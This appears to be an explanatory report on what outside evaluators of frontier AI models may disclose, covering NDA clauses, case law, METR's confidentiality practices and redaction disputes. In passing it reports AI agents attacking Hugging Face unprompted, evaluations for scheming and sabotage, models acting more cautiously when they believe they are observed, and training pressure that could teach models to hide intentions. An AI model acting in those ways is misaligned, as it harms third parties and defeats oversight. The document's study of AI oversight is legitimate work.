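# What auditors of frontier AI models may and must disclose about dangerous findings

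## Who audits frontier models, and who could be told what they find?

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, build them and decide who can examine a model before its public release. For some years they have let outside evaluators test models for abilities that could contribute to severe harm, such as helping with weapons or cyberattacks. OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing* traces the practice at that company to GPT-4, released in 2023. Evaluators usually work by voluntary agreement, and they usually sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that forbids them to reveal information it defines as confidential.

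Some of what evaluators learn concerns the safety of people outside the company. Contracts, reporting laws, whistleblower statutes and secrecy rules together govern what an evaluator may say about these findings, what someone must disclose, and what must stay private, though they do not settle every case.

### The outside parties

The research organisations METR and Apollo Research do much of the best-known auditing work. METR, a nonprofit, studies how far models can act on their own and how well companies monitor them. Apollo specialises in scheming, which is when a model covertly works against its developer's intentions. According to its *Scheming research*, Apollo tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for strategic deception, scheming and sabotage, and compared the model with checkpoints (copies saved earlier in its development).

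Commercial firms and governments test models too. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), a set of developers' answers to a safety questionnaire, OpenAI listed the testers of its o3 model. They included METR, Apollo, Pattern Labs (a security company now called Irregular), the US government body now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). OpenAI added that it reports on their findings in its system cards, the documents it publishes with each model, "where possible and relevant", which OpenAI judges for itself.

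None of these bodies is an auditor in the strict sense of an outside body that checks a developer against a law or a standard and issues a formal report. That may change soon, as California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits, according to News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). In the meantime, six companies have voluntarily promised audits in an accord signed at the White House in September 2026. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* described the accord as self-regulation. In December, the companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) set a deadline of 31 December 2026 for each to hire an external auditor, but no deadline for the auditor to finish, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). It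 is not clear what the auditors will audit against. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* noted in September that the field has no agreed standard for a rigorous audit.

People in the field use "audit" loosely. An evaluation measures what a model can do or tends to do. In red teaming, testers deliberately attack a model, trying to get past its safeguards as a malicious user would. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines a frontier AI audit as verifying a developer's safety and security claims and assessing its systems and practices against relevant standards, with deep access to non-public information. In embedded evaluation, outsiders work inside the company with some of the access that its own staff have.

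Embedded evaluation, the newest of these, grew out of an incident in 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, without being asked to. Until then, evaluators had mostly tested the final version of a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught the attack, because the trouble arose much earlier in development. In September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed putting evaluators inside the companies, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised them "employee-like access". By November Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, according to Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: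 Apollo, METR, the nonprofit lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that analyses the internal workings of models.

The arrangements at OpenAI are narrower than promised. Apollo has six people inside the company for four months, under what Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "scoped rules of access". Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week stay and says the access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that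 it expects to deepen the relationships. Limits on access affect disclosure as well as testing, because evaluators can't disclose what they haven't seen.

These bodies vary in how independent they are. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and approves the staff. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, who will use its results to improve their models. Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought the arrangement looked a lot like contract work. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who told Krywko he had audited around 30 AI companies, worries that auditors who get a desk and go to the Friday drinks end up as friends of the people they assess. Others suspect the evaluators of the opposite bias. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for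 trusted AI cops*, reported that some had been attacked for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that took up AI risk early.

### What an evaluator can find

A finding is anything an evaluator learns that bears on risk. The simplest kind is a dangerous capability, which means the model can do something that could contribute to severe harm, even if no one has been harmed yet. Another is a weak safeguard, such as a filter that a determined user can get around or a monitor that misses bad behaviour. Developers usually look for these in that order. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) sets out a procedure on behalf of the industry in which a developer first tests whether a model has crossed a capability threshold and, if it has, whether the safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

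The difference affects how much can safely be made public. A working method for defeating a model's safeguards would help an attacker a great deal, at least until the developer repairs them, while a bare statement that the model can help with a cyberattack would help very little.

An incident is something that has already happened, like the attack on Hugging Face. Outsiders can learn of an incident when a developer asks them to investigate it, as OpenAI asked two evaluators to do after that attack. Embedded evaluators may also find incidents that nobody has reported. Part of Apollo's task is to check whether models have tried to subvert their developer's controls during internal use, and METR is to search the records of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (a stage of training by trial and reward) for misbehaviour that the company's own tests missed.

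The last kind of finding concerns the company more than the model. An evaluator may discover that a developer has broken a law, departed from its own safety policy, or told the public something untrue. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to look for such problems by checking companies against their stated policies, applicable regulations and industry best practice. Publishing these findings would rarely help a criminal, but it could badly hurt the developer with regulators, investors and others. The public-safety argument for silence is therefore weakest here, and the commercial motive for it is strongest.

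One finding can fall under several of these headings. If a model helps users with weapons after its developer announced that it cannot, the evaluator has found a dangerous capability, a weak safeguard and a false public claim.

People can also reasonably dispute an auditor's findings. The Frontier Model Forum notes that evaluators' results are hard to compare because they lack common technical standards, and that small changes in a prompt's wording can shift a model's score. It also warns reviewers that results from a test of biological weapons risk may reflect general knowledge of microbiology instead of any ability to make a weapon. Models also react to being watched. Transluce gave models the same tasks and varied only who they believed they were talking to. Krywko reported that they were somewhat more cautious when they believed they were answering AI company employees, though the effects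 were small on average. A developer that rejects an alarming result may therefore be right, so disclosure rules have to work for findings that are disputed, including some that will turn out to be wrong.

### Who could hear of it

Auditors nearly always tell the developer's staff first, which makes sense because they are the people who can fix the problem. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR wrote a private report for each participating company, and it wrote the public version only after the companies had approved which non-public information could be released. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI wants assessors to give it time to fix what they find before they publish.

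A company's board can overrule managers who want to go ahead with a release. Transluce's complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can take complaints directly to that committee. Brundage and colleagues likewise propose that, for audits generally, boards, executives and in some cases regulators get full reports, while everyone else gets summaries or redacted versions.

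A regulator that receives a finding may have legal powers over the developer and owes it no loyalty. How much the regulator can do with the finding depends on those powers and on whether it has staff who can interpret the evidence.

Some findings would be useful to other developers, because a technique that defeats one model's safeguards may well defeat another's. But these developers are also competitors, so a company will be reluctant to let an evaluator describe its model's weaknesses to them.

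Auditors could also warn the people at risk. Sometimes these people are easy to identify. If agents are attacking a company's servers, for example, that company can act on a warning within the hour. But a biological weapon puts nearly everybody at risk, so warning them means publishing the finding. Publication also reaches customers, investors, insurers and voters, who hear nothing through private channels, and it is the only form of disclosure that cannot be reversed.

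### May, must and must not

An evaluator *must* disclose a finding if a law or contract requires it, and *must not* if a law or contract forbids it. Otherwise the evaluator *may* disclose, and whether they do depends on their judgement and courage.

An auditor may be allowed to share a finding with some audiences but not others. Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. It must not publish results about that model, but its full findings go to the board committee. Transluce may publish results about released models once OpenAI has seen the report and had the chance to request redactions.

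Who has a duty to report matters just as much. A law that requires a developer to report an incident doesn't require the evaluator who discovered it to say anything, unless the law also covers evaluators. A statute may also require someone to tell an official what they have promised a company to keep secret, in which case one obligation has to override the other.

An evaluator that may disclose its findings, but doesn't have to, is in the weakest of the three positions and probably the most common one. A developer risks little by permitting publication if the evaluator would rather not publish. An evaluator that depends on the developer's goodwill for future access to models has a reason to be tactful, even if no contract mentions it.

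### What secrecy buys, and what it hides

Evaluators agree to confidentiality in exchange for access. Few developers would otherwise show outsiders their training records, source code and unreleased models, which rivals and thieves would like to have. Brundage and colleagues, who want far more outside scrutiny than exists now, accept that many safety-relevant details are legitimately confidential. Confidentiality also limits misuse, because a report that explained how a model helps with a weapon in enough detail for readers to check the claim would itself give them some help with the weapon.

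The same promise lets a developer withhold a result it dislikes. Brundage and colleagues observe that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information, and that outsiders with only public information cannot tell whether unfavorable findings were softened or withheld. Amodei has conceded a similar point about Anthropic's own risk reports, which run to hundreds of pages, writing that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

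Amodei would give embedded evaluators the right to publish, while Anthropic would keep the right to redact material that is security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary. The company could not redact a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Chiodo told Krywko that a company which reserves any right to hold things back has "already lost the game in terms of safety". That goes too far for weapons findings, because somebody must be able to remove dangerous passages. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, made a better objection, that redactions will be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". An embarrassing passage is often also proprietary, and under Amodei's terms the developer would decide which description applies.

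Apollo's agreement with OpenAI contains a partial answer. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, though again not simply because the conclusion is unfavourable. Apollo may then explain publicly how the removals affect its conclusions, so readers can at least learn that something is missing. But if the evaluator and the developer disagree about what a test showed, readers may need the missing evidence to judge who is right.

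### A hypothetical case

Suppose an evaluator working under an NDA tests a developer's unreleased model and concludes that it gives novices serious help towards a biological weapon. The developer's safety staff dispute the result, arguing that the test measured textbook knowledge and is weak evidence of what a novice could really do. The company plans to release the model on schedule. Nobody has been harmed, and no one outside the two organisations knows that they disagree.

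## What do confidentiality agreements stop evaluators from saying?

The contracts for the first outside tests of frontier models allowed evaluators to share their findings only with the developer. METR took part in those tests, which covered OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. Its 2024 post *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* says it did not audit either model, partly because NDAs covered all of the work and METR had no "right or responsibility" to share what it found outside the companies. Nobody formally expected the results to influence a release, either.

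METR had neither a right nor a responsibility to disclose. An NDA removes only the right, so without one METR could have warned people but would not have been required to.

### The clauses OpenAI has published

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) ends with excerpts, which OpenAI calls illustrative, from its contracts with evaluators. They appear to come from more than one agreement, because two use "Supplier" for the evaluator and the third uses the terms "Receiving Party" and "Researcher". An evaluator may therefore have signed the strict wording without the exceptions that appear elsewhere in the excerpts.

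The publications clause lets the evaluator make non-commercial use of its own work product (roughly, whatever it creates or discovers on the job) in research, teaching and academic publication. That use must not reveal OpenAI's confidential information without advance written permission. The evaluator also needs OpenAI to review and approve the text in writing before "any publication or disclosure", which seems to cover a private briefing as well as a paper. The excerpt sets no deadline for OpenAI's answer and no limit on its reasons for refusing. Under some contracts, OpenAI owns the evaluator's results and licenses them back to the evaluator.

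This clause makes unreleased models, their outputs, and any work product from using them confidential. A model counts as unreleased if it is not available to the general public on the evaluator's proposed publication date. Each version or snapshot counts separately, so results from an unreleased version stay confidential even if another version has been released.

The confidentiality clause is broader. It covers any information about OpenAI's business, products, technology or research that the evaluator gets in connection with its work, which can include minor details. METR (2025) disclosed in a footnote that, when it reviewed OpenAI's safety tests for the gpt-oss models, OpenAI asked it to delete a reference to an earlier draft of a paper because the company considers such drafts confidential. The clause also covers all the evaluator's work product, whether or not the model is public, and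 the terms of the contract itself, so an evaluator that signed it could not tell readers what it had agreed to.

The evaluator must not disclose any of this to others or use it for anything except its work for OpenAI. On a strict reading, an evaluator that found a way around OpenAI's safeguards could not try the same method on a competitor's model. The clause exempts information that the evaluator already had, properly received from someone else, or finds in the public domain through no fault of its own. If OpenAI publishes a summary of the tests in a system card, the evaluator can repeat that summary.

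If these two clauses are in the same contract, the evaluator's right to publish only lets it ask for permission. Its results are confidential because they are its work product, and it needs written permission to reveal anything confidential.

The exceptions clause, from the agreement with a "Receiving Party", is less restrictive. It ends the duty of secrecy two years after a piece of information is disclosed, unless the information is a trade secret, which stays confidential as long as it remains one. It also exempts material in a non-commercial research publication from confidentiality if OpenAI has approved it in writing, or if it results from a version of the technology that OpenAI has made generally available.

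US law, broadly, treats information as a trade secret if it has economic value because others don't know it and its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A training method easily qualifies. A finding that a model can help a novice make a weapon much less clearly qualifies, since it describes what a product can do, not how to build the product. But a developer could argue that the transcripts behind the finding reveal how its safeguards work. It is also unclear how the two-year period applies to results the evaluator produced itself, because OpenAI never "disclosed" those to anyone.

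### Tests in March, release in May, a paper in June

Suppose an evaluator tests a model in March 2026, OpenAI releases it in May, and the evaluator wants to publish a non-commercial paper in June without asking permission. What the paper can include depends on which confidentiality clause the evaluator signed and which version of the model it tested.

| Material in the June paper | Publications clause | Confidentiality clause | Exceptions clause |
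|---|---|---|---|
| March results, where the tested version is the one released in May | No longer from an unreleased model, but OpenAI must still approve the paper | Confidential, as work product | Probably free |
| March results from an earlier checkpoint, or from a version with its safeguards removed | Confidential | Confidential | Confidential until about March 2028, and longer for trade secrets |
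| New results from the public model, obtained outside the contract | Not covered | Not covered, if the tests use nothing learned in confidence | Free |
| What OpenAI explained in March about the model's training | Confidential | Confidential | Confidential until March 2028, and longer for trade secrets |

The row about checkpoints and stripped-down versions matters most for dangerous capabilities. Evaluators often test a "helpful-only" version, which OpenAI trains to answer any request, even a harmful one, to find out what a model could do in the worst case. OpenAI gave biosecurity and cybersecurity testers versions of GPT-5 both with and without safety mitigations. The public never gets the helpful-only version, so the release in May does not let evaluators disclose those results.

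An evaluator can get round some of these restrictions by repeating its tests on the public model. After a model's release, OpenAI lets evaluators publish without its approval if they run the tests independently on the deployed model, according to the Future of Life Institute's late 2025 comparison of companies' practices. But the repeated tests may miss the danger. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out that a deployed model's safeguards can hide what it is capable of, and that query limits may leave too few results for statistical significance.

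The repeated tests also come too late to affect the release. In April, when a warning could still have changed the decision, none of the three clauses would have let the evaluator publish its results without OpenAI's permission.

Terms at other companies varied, according to the Future of Life Institute, which relied partly on the companies' own answers. Anthropic and xAI let evaluators publish after a company review and possible redaction. The Chinese developer Z.ai said that evaluators could publish without its approval once the model was released. At Google DeepMind, outside testers chose their own methods, but the company's staff rated the severity of the results and wrote the reports. The institute mentions no right for those testers to publish, and Google did not name them individually. The institute found no information on external testing at Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba.

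### Disclosure "required by law"

The exceptions clause also permits disclosures that a law or court order requires, so an evaluator could comply with a subpoena for its test results. It must make "diligent reasonable efforts" to limit what it reveals, seek confidential treatment or a protective order (a court's instruction to keep evidence out of public view), and let OpenAI take part in the proceeding.

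The evaluator might think that officials should know about the disputed weapons finding before the release. But if no statute orders the evaluator to report it, the law does not "require" the disclosure, and the exception for legally required disclosures does not obviously cover a voluntary warning to a regulator. An official could solve the problem by issuing a formal demand, if the agency has that power, but would first have to know that the finding existed.

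OpenAI gives its own employees clearer permission to report concerns to the government. It says its Raising Concerns Policy recognises their right to make reports to government agencies, including the Securities and Exchange Commission and the California Attorney General's Office. The excerpts from the evaluators' contracts contain no such sentence, though the full contracts may, and some statutes override an NDA whatever it contains. Still, an evaluator's staff should not have to hire a lawyer to learn whether they can tell a regulator about a weapons risk. Adding one sentence to the contracts would settle the question without exposing OpenAI's trade secrets, since it could require the evaluator to mark the material as confidential.

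### How METR keeps secrets

Evaluators also have their own confidentiality rules, and METR's are in some ways stricter than a contract would need to be. As of February 2026, METR described six levels of confidentiality, from public to "internally siloed". The levels cover its relationships with labs, its policy work and its funding, as well as models. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's model they are testing, and only they can see the model's output.

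Those researchers refer to each unreleased model by an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and to its maker as the "playful-panda lab", even when everyone in the conversation knows which company that is. New staff practise deflecting sensitive questions in mock questioning. METR also keeps a log of slips and near-misses. Its list of easy mistakes includes naming a project in a calendar entry shown on a meeting-room display, and betting in public prediction markets on subjects where METR may have inside knowledge.

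The list also includes confirming that METR does *not* have access to something. If staff said so whenever they lacked access to a model, a refusal to comment would reveal that they had it. The reasoning is sound, but it means that a journalist or official who asks whether METR has tested a particular unreleased model should get the same answer whether METR has found nothing, found something alarming or never seen the model.

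METR also tells its staff not to comment on labs based on non-public information. They can point out that a company's published safety framework lacks a component that METR recommends, or that METR found one model more capable than another on general autonomy tasks. Except in official communications, they should avoid blanket statements, such as that no lab is close to having a model that can do a certain task, because such a remark from someone who has seen unreleased models would leak information. The rule prevents false reassurance as well as alarm, but it also keeps some of the people who know most about frontier models from speaking freely about them, even in general terms.

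These precautions are part of what METR offers a developer. A company that lets outsiders see an unreleased model wants to know that they won't talk about it in public places, and an evaluator with a record of leaks would get less access.

### Why developers want these terms

OpenAI says it uses NDAs so that it can share non-public information with assessors. It reviews their publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and says it tries to enable publication that advances understanding of safety. It offers to pay assessors, though some decline, and says payment never depends on the results.

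Charnock and colleagues point out that an evaluator who can retrain a model or inspect its safety filters learns how to defeat them, which would help an attacker if that knowledge leaked. Even with fairly shallow access, an outsider can work out facts about a model's size and architecture from the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. Evaluators who work for several companies may also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Charnock and colleagues consider leaks unlikely and think developers can limit the danger with measures common in other industries, such as temporary accounts, on-site reading rooms and logs of who opened which file.

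They also mention that a leak could damage a developer's reputation by making concerning behaviour public. That risk explains why a company would want a broad NDA, but it is a poor reason for the public to accept one. Security and trade secrets can justify withholding a method, a transcript or an architectural detail, but seldom the evaluator's conclusion.

A developer also doesn't need a veto to keep a report accurate. Evaluators make mistakes, and a developer that knows its own model may catch them. It can do this by reading a draft and sending comments, and perhaps by having a reply printed alongside the report.

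### What evaluators have asked for

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has tried to set common terms with AEF-1, a standard that lists minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations. It requires "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated" (quoted in Charnock and colleagues). The company must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator, and the evaluator must disclose potential conflicts of interest. METR included a completed copy of the standard's checklist in its *Frontier Risk Report*. Transluce will use AEF-1 to document the conditions of its work at OpenAI.

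AEF-1 leaves evaluators' NDAs unchanged. So far it has mainly let readers see the conditions under which an evaluator worked, so they can discount the results if the conditions were poor. That depends on the checklist containing the right questions, and Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that it doesn't. One question is whether staff on an evaluation *simultaneously* work for the developer or its direct competitors. For METR's assessment of Anthropic before the company's stock market listing, the answer was "No", which was literally correct, even though one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job. He notes that medical journals commonly ask about the previous few years as well.

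Most redactions are negotiable, but an evaluator who hopes to work for the developer, or to get access to its next model, has a reason not to fight over a deleted paragraph. Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 can't deal with the pressure that the prospect of future access puts on current evaluations, and it is hard to see how any disclosure form could.

An open letter went further in September 2026, after several companies had promised to embed evaluators. More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. They asked companies to limit the scope of NDAs and to allow evaluators "prompt and unfiltered communication" with boards and other privileged oversight bodies. They also asked that evaluators be able to publish both findings and evidence, with companies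 redacting only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, individual privacy, security and public safety.

The letter also calls for a time limit on the redaction process, though not on the redactions themselves, so that a company could not delay a report indefinitely by continuing to review it. For evaluators that reach unflattering conclusions, it calls for reasonable protections against retaliatory lawsuits and for funding that would continue if they had a dispute with the developer.

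These terms would be a large improvement on the 2025 excerpts, mainly because the company would need a reason from a fixed list to remove anything. The list still includes intellectual property, which a developer can interpret very broadly. The letter also doesn't explicitly mention regulators, so an evaluator with an urgent warning would have to rely on the phrase "other privileged oversight bodies" or wait until publication.

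### The terms OpenAI agreed to in November 2026

OpenAI's agreements with its embedded assessors meet some of these demands. The terms are no longer secret, whereas the earlier clause made the contract itself confidential. Apollo Research has the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work, which it calls "meta-transparency" and describes as an essential part of its pilot. Transluce will report what access it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. It can also take a dispute over redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the board's safety committee.

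The redaction terms are looser than the letter's. OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property "and other non-public information", which covers nearly everything an embedded evaluator would see. Transluce's announcement mentions no time limit on the process and no protection against lawsuits. The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is also absent from the letter. Three of Transluce's leaders, including its chief executive, Jacob Steinhardt, had signed the letter in a personal capacity two months earlier. That Transluce accepted weaker protections suggests evaluators have little bargaining power, though Transluce describes the pilot as a first step and plans a fuller assessment in early 2027.

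Apollo's agreement has an unusual rule about conversations with OpenAI employees. According to the terms that Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo can publish information from these conversations only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may disclose that it declined. The rule has a fair justification, since an engineer's casual remark may be wrong or out of date. But it also gives OpenAI some control over whether Apollo can publish the kind of evidence most likely to embarrass the company.

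NPR reported that Apollo must also involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company has not approved in advance, even if the employee approached Apollo first. Employees outside the approved group therefore can't confide in Apollo's evaluators. OpenAI told NPR that it has a process for getting company statements about things assessors learn informally.

Amodei's list of permitted grounds for redaction at Anthropic includes legally privileged material, which the open letter's list does not.

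### What a breach would cost

The excerpts contain no clause on remedies, so ordinary contract law is the best guide to what would happen if an evaluator broke its NDA. The developer would probably first ask a court for an injunction, an order forbidding publication. It would often have time, because an evaluator that follows the review procedure must submit its text before publishing. Courts generally grant injunctions where money could not repair the harm, and the loss of a secret is a standard example. An evaluator that ignored the order would be in contempt of court.

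After publication, the developer could sue for damages. Its losses might be hard to prove, but a delayed release or a lost customer could cost a frontier developer more than a nonprofit evaluator has. If the disclosure included trade secrets, the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 would allow a separate claim, with additional damages of up to twice the loss if the misappropriation was wilful and malicious. The right to free speech offers little protection to someone who has promised silence. In *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991), the US Supreme Court held that the First Amendment did not bar a man from suing two newspapers that had named him as a source after promising not to.

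Courts sometimes refuse to enforce a contract because enforcing it would harm the public. The usual American test, in the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, is whether a public policy against enforcement clearly outweighs the interest in holding people to their word. The surveying firm in *Lachman v. Sperry-Sun Well Surveying Company*, a 1972 federal appeals case, was in a position much like an evaluator's. The owners of an oil well had hired it to survey the well and keep the results confidential. The survey showed that the well ran under a neighbour's land, the firm told the neighbour, and the owners sued. The court refused to enforce a promise that served to conceal a wrong against someone else.

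*Lachman* would help an evaluator that discovered a developer breaking the law. It would help less with the disputed weapons finding, because releasing a dangerous model is not necessarily illegal and any victims are not yet identifiable. In *EEOC v. Astra USA* (1996), another appeals court refused to let a company use settlement agreements to stop employees from talking to the federal agency investigating it for sexual harassment. The decision supports disclosure to regulators, but the agency in that case had a statutory duty to investigate and had already begun investigating.

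How much a person discloses matters too. In *Cafasso v. General Dynamics C4 Systems* (2011), an employee who suspected fraud against the government copied a vast quantity of the company's files. The court enforced the employee's confidentiality agreement and indicated that any exception for whistleblowers would cover only documents they reasonably needed for their claim.

English law, which could matter to an evaluator based in London, can protect disclosure even when nobody has done wrong. In *Lion Laboratories v Evans* (1984), two former employees had given a newspaper internal documents that cast doubt on the accuracy of a breath-testing machine police were using to prosecute drivers. The Court of Appeal allowed publication because innocent people might be convicted, though one judge warned that the public interest is sometimes better served by going to the police or another responsible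 body than to the press.

None of these cases involved an AI evaluator, but together they suggest that an evaluator with a serious finding would be safest giving a regulator its conclusion and as little evidence as necessary. Posting its transcripts online would be the riskiest option. Even reporting to a regulator carries real risk when the developer disputes the result, because a judge would have to weigh the public interest in a warning that might be mistaken.

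The developer can also stop working with the evaluator without going to court, since most of this testing is voluntary. Other developers might become warier of the evaluator too. Even if a court refused to enforce the NDA, it would not normally order the developer to let the evaluator test its next model.

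## How much have outside evaluators been able to publish?

Evaluators have mostly negotiated with developers over what they can publish instead of testing their contracts in court. METR's record shows the results most clearly because its reports usually describe the terms of its work. By late 2026, METR could publish its main conclusions, including critical ones, without a developer's approval, but it could publish much less of the evidence.

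METR has described five engagements in enough detail to compare. Two were reviews of reports in which Anthropic argued that its Claude models were very unlikely to help cause a catastrophe by acting on their own. METR published these as *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) and *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026). METR's *Frontier Risk Report* (May 2026) covers the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. The attack on Hugging Face led to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The most recent, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), covers how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research.

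| Engagement | What METR could see | The developer's power over the text | What readers did not get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of Anthropic's report, October 2025 | Unredacted drafts, internal documents, answers from staff | Review before publication, under an NDA | Anthropic's answers to a checklist |
| Review of Anthropic's report, March 2026 | Unredacted report, answers to more than two dozen questions | Redaction, and a veto over the whole review | Some detail about changes in training |
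| *Frontier Risk Report*, May 2026 | The four companies' most capable internal models, and non-public information about their use | Redaction of non-public facts, and a right to leave silently | Some supporting details |
| Hugging Face investigation, August 2026 | About 1,300 transcripts, over six days at OpenAI | Redaction of non-public information | Most of the quoted model reasoning, and some numbers |
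| Pace of research at Anthropic, November 2026 | Internal data and staff interviews, over eleven weeks | Redaction of non-public information | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

### From vetoes to redactions

In October 2025 Anthropic reviewed METR's text before publication, as the NDA between them required. METR had an informal understanding that the company would check for confidential information and not try to change conclusions about risk. Anthropic made no changes, but if it had objected to a conclusion, an informal understanding would have given METR little protection. METR also says it received permission to talk to Apollo Research about Apollo's tests of an early version of the same model, so the confidentiality terms apparently limited what evaluators could tell each other.

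In March 2026 Anthropic had an explicit veto over METR's whole review. METR said the process was still a pilot and that it wanted future agreements to allow only redactions. Anthropic didn't use the veto. It had let METR say publicly from the start that a review was under way. That made a quiet veto difficult, because people would have asked what had happened to the review. METR did reword one minor criticism to reveal less about how training had changed between two Claude models.

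METR's reviews were critical despite these powers. Anthropic's report relied partly on a survey in which none of 16 employees believed the model could soon be made to replace an entry-level researcher. METR pointed out that five of them had first answered that this was likely or already possible, and had changed their answers after the company followed up. Two months later, METR (2026) criticized a different Anthropic report more strongly, writing that its section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion.

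METR's questions and criticisms also led Anthropic to change its report before anything was public. METR's first draft in 2025 listed 23 problems with the report and its final version listed 12, partly because Anthropic had fixed some of them. In one case, Anthropic had told METR that training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers. (Such pressure matters because it can teach a model to hide bad intentions.) When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised its report. A reader who saw only METR's final review could underestimate how many problems there had been, so in March METR published a list of the points it had dropped after Anthropic's revisions.

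None of the four companies had the right to approve the text of the *Frontier Risk Report*. They received a draft a week before publication as a courtesy, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments. METR called this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements, which required it to submit certain reports for approval.

But METR also let any company leave the pilot, for any reason, until that company approved the release of its non-public information, and METR would not have announced the departure. A company that disliked its private report could therefore have stayed out of the public one, and readers can't tell whether the four companies in the report were the only ones that started. This option probably made it easier to recruit companies for an unprecedented exercise, and METR admits that its need for good relationships with them influenced the decision to offer it. Still,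 companies with something to hide had more reason to leave, so the option could make the industry look safer than it is.

Anthropic offered better terms that autumn, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. According to 春夏冬's Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026), the team had six members and Anthropic could not veto publication of their risk analysis.

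### What the developers removed

Anthropic asked METR in 2025 to comment publicly on the passages it planned to remove from its own report, and to judge them by four criteria. METR used the same four in March 2026:

- *Scope*: what kind of material the company removed, and how much.
- *Justification*: whether METR agreed with the reasons the company gave in public.
- *Balance*: whether the redactions struck a reasonable balance between the company's legitimate interests and society's interest in transparency.
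- *Materiality*: whether the missing passages mattered to any of METR's substantive disagreements with the report.

The 2025 redactions were fairly small. They covered how Anthropic filters its training data, how it trains its models, how successive models differ, and how far some internal research had progressed. METR thought them reasonable, since the details could have helped competitors and would have added little to public understanding. It did ask Anthropic to summarise the redacted material on differences between models, because METR's view of the risk drew on it. Anthropic then stated in the public version that it had given METR an estimate of how much it had scaled up training, but did not publish the estimate.

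Of the five redactions in March 2026, Anthropic labelled four as protecting intellectual property. METR found that one of those four contained no intellectual property, though it was commercially sensitive. Anthropic labelled the fifth "public safety", which METR thought should have read "public safety and operational security". METR accepted all five on balance, but believed that Anthropic could have published some of the information in one passage with little downside. This kind of review is a useful check on developers overusing the label "proprietary", and it places almost no burden on the developer, because the reviewer has already seen the passages.

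The check does not cover information that the developer never put in its report. Anthropic gave METR some information in private correspondence in 2026, and METR did not assess whether it belonged in the public version. The February report that METR criticised in May contained no redactions, but it relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests and a staff survey. METR did not review whether leaving that evidence out was appropriate. A developer can avoid redactions by writing less in the first place, so the number of redactions is a poor measure of openness.

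Developers have also removed material from METR's reports. Lucas Sato of METR wrote in an online comment that its 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 was missing details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report to OpenAI. He wrote that none of it had affected METR's conclusions.

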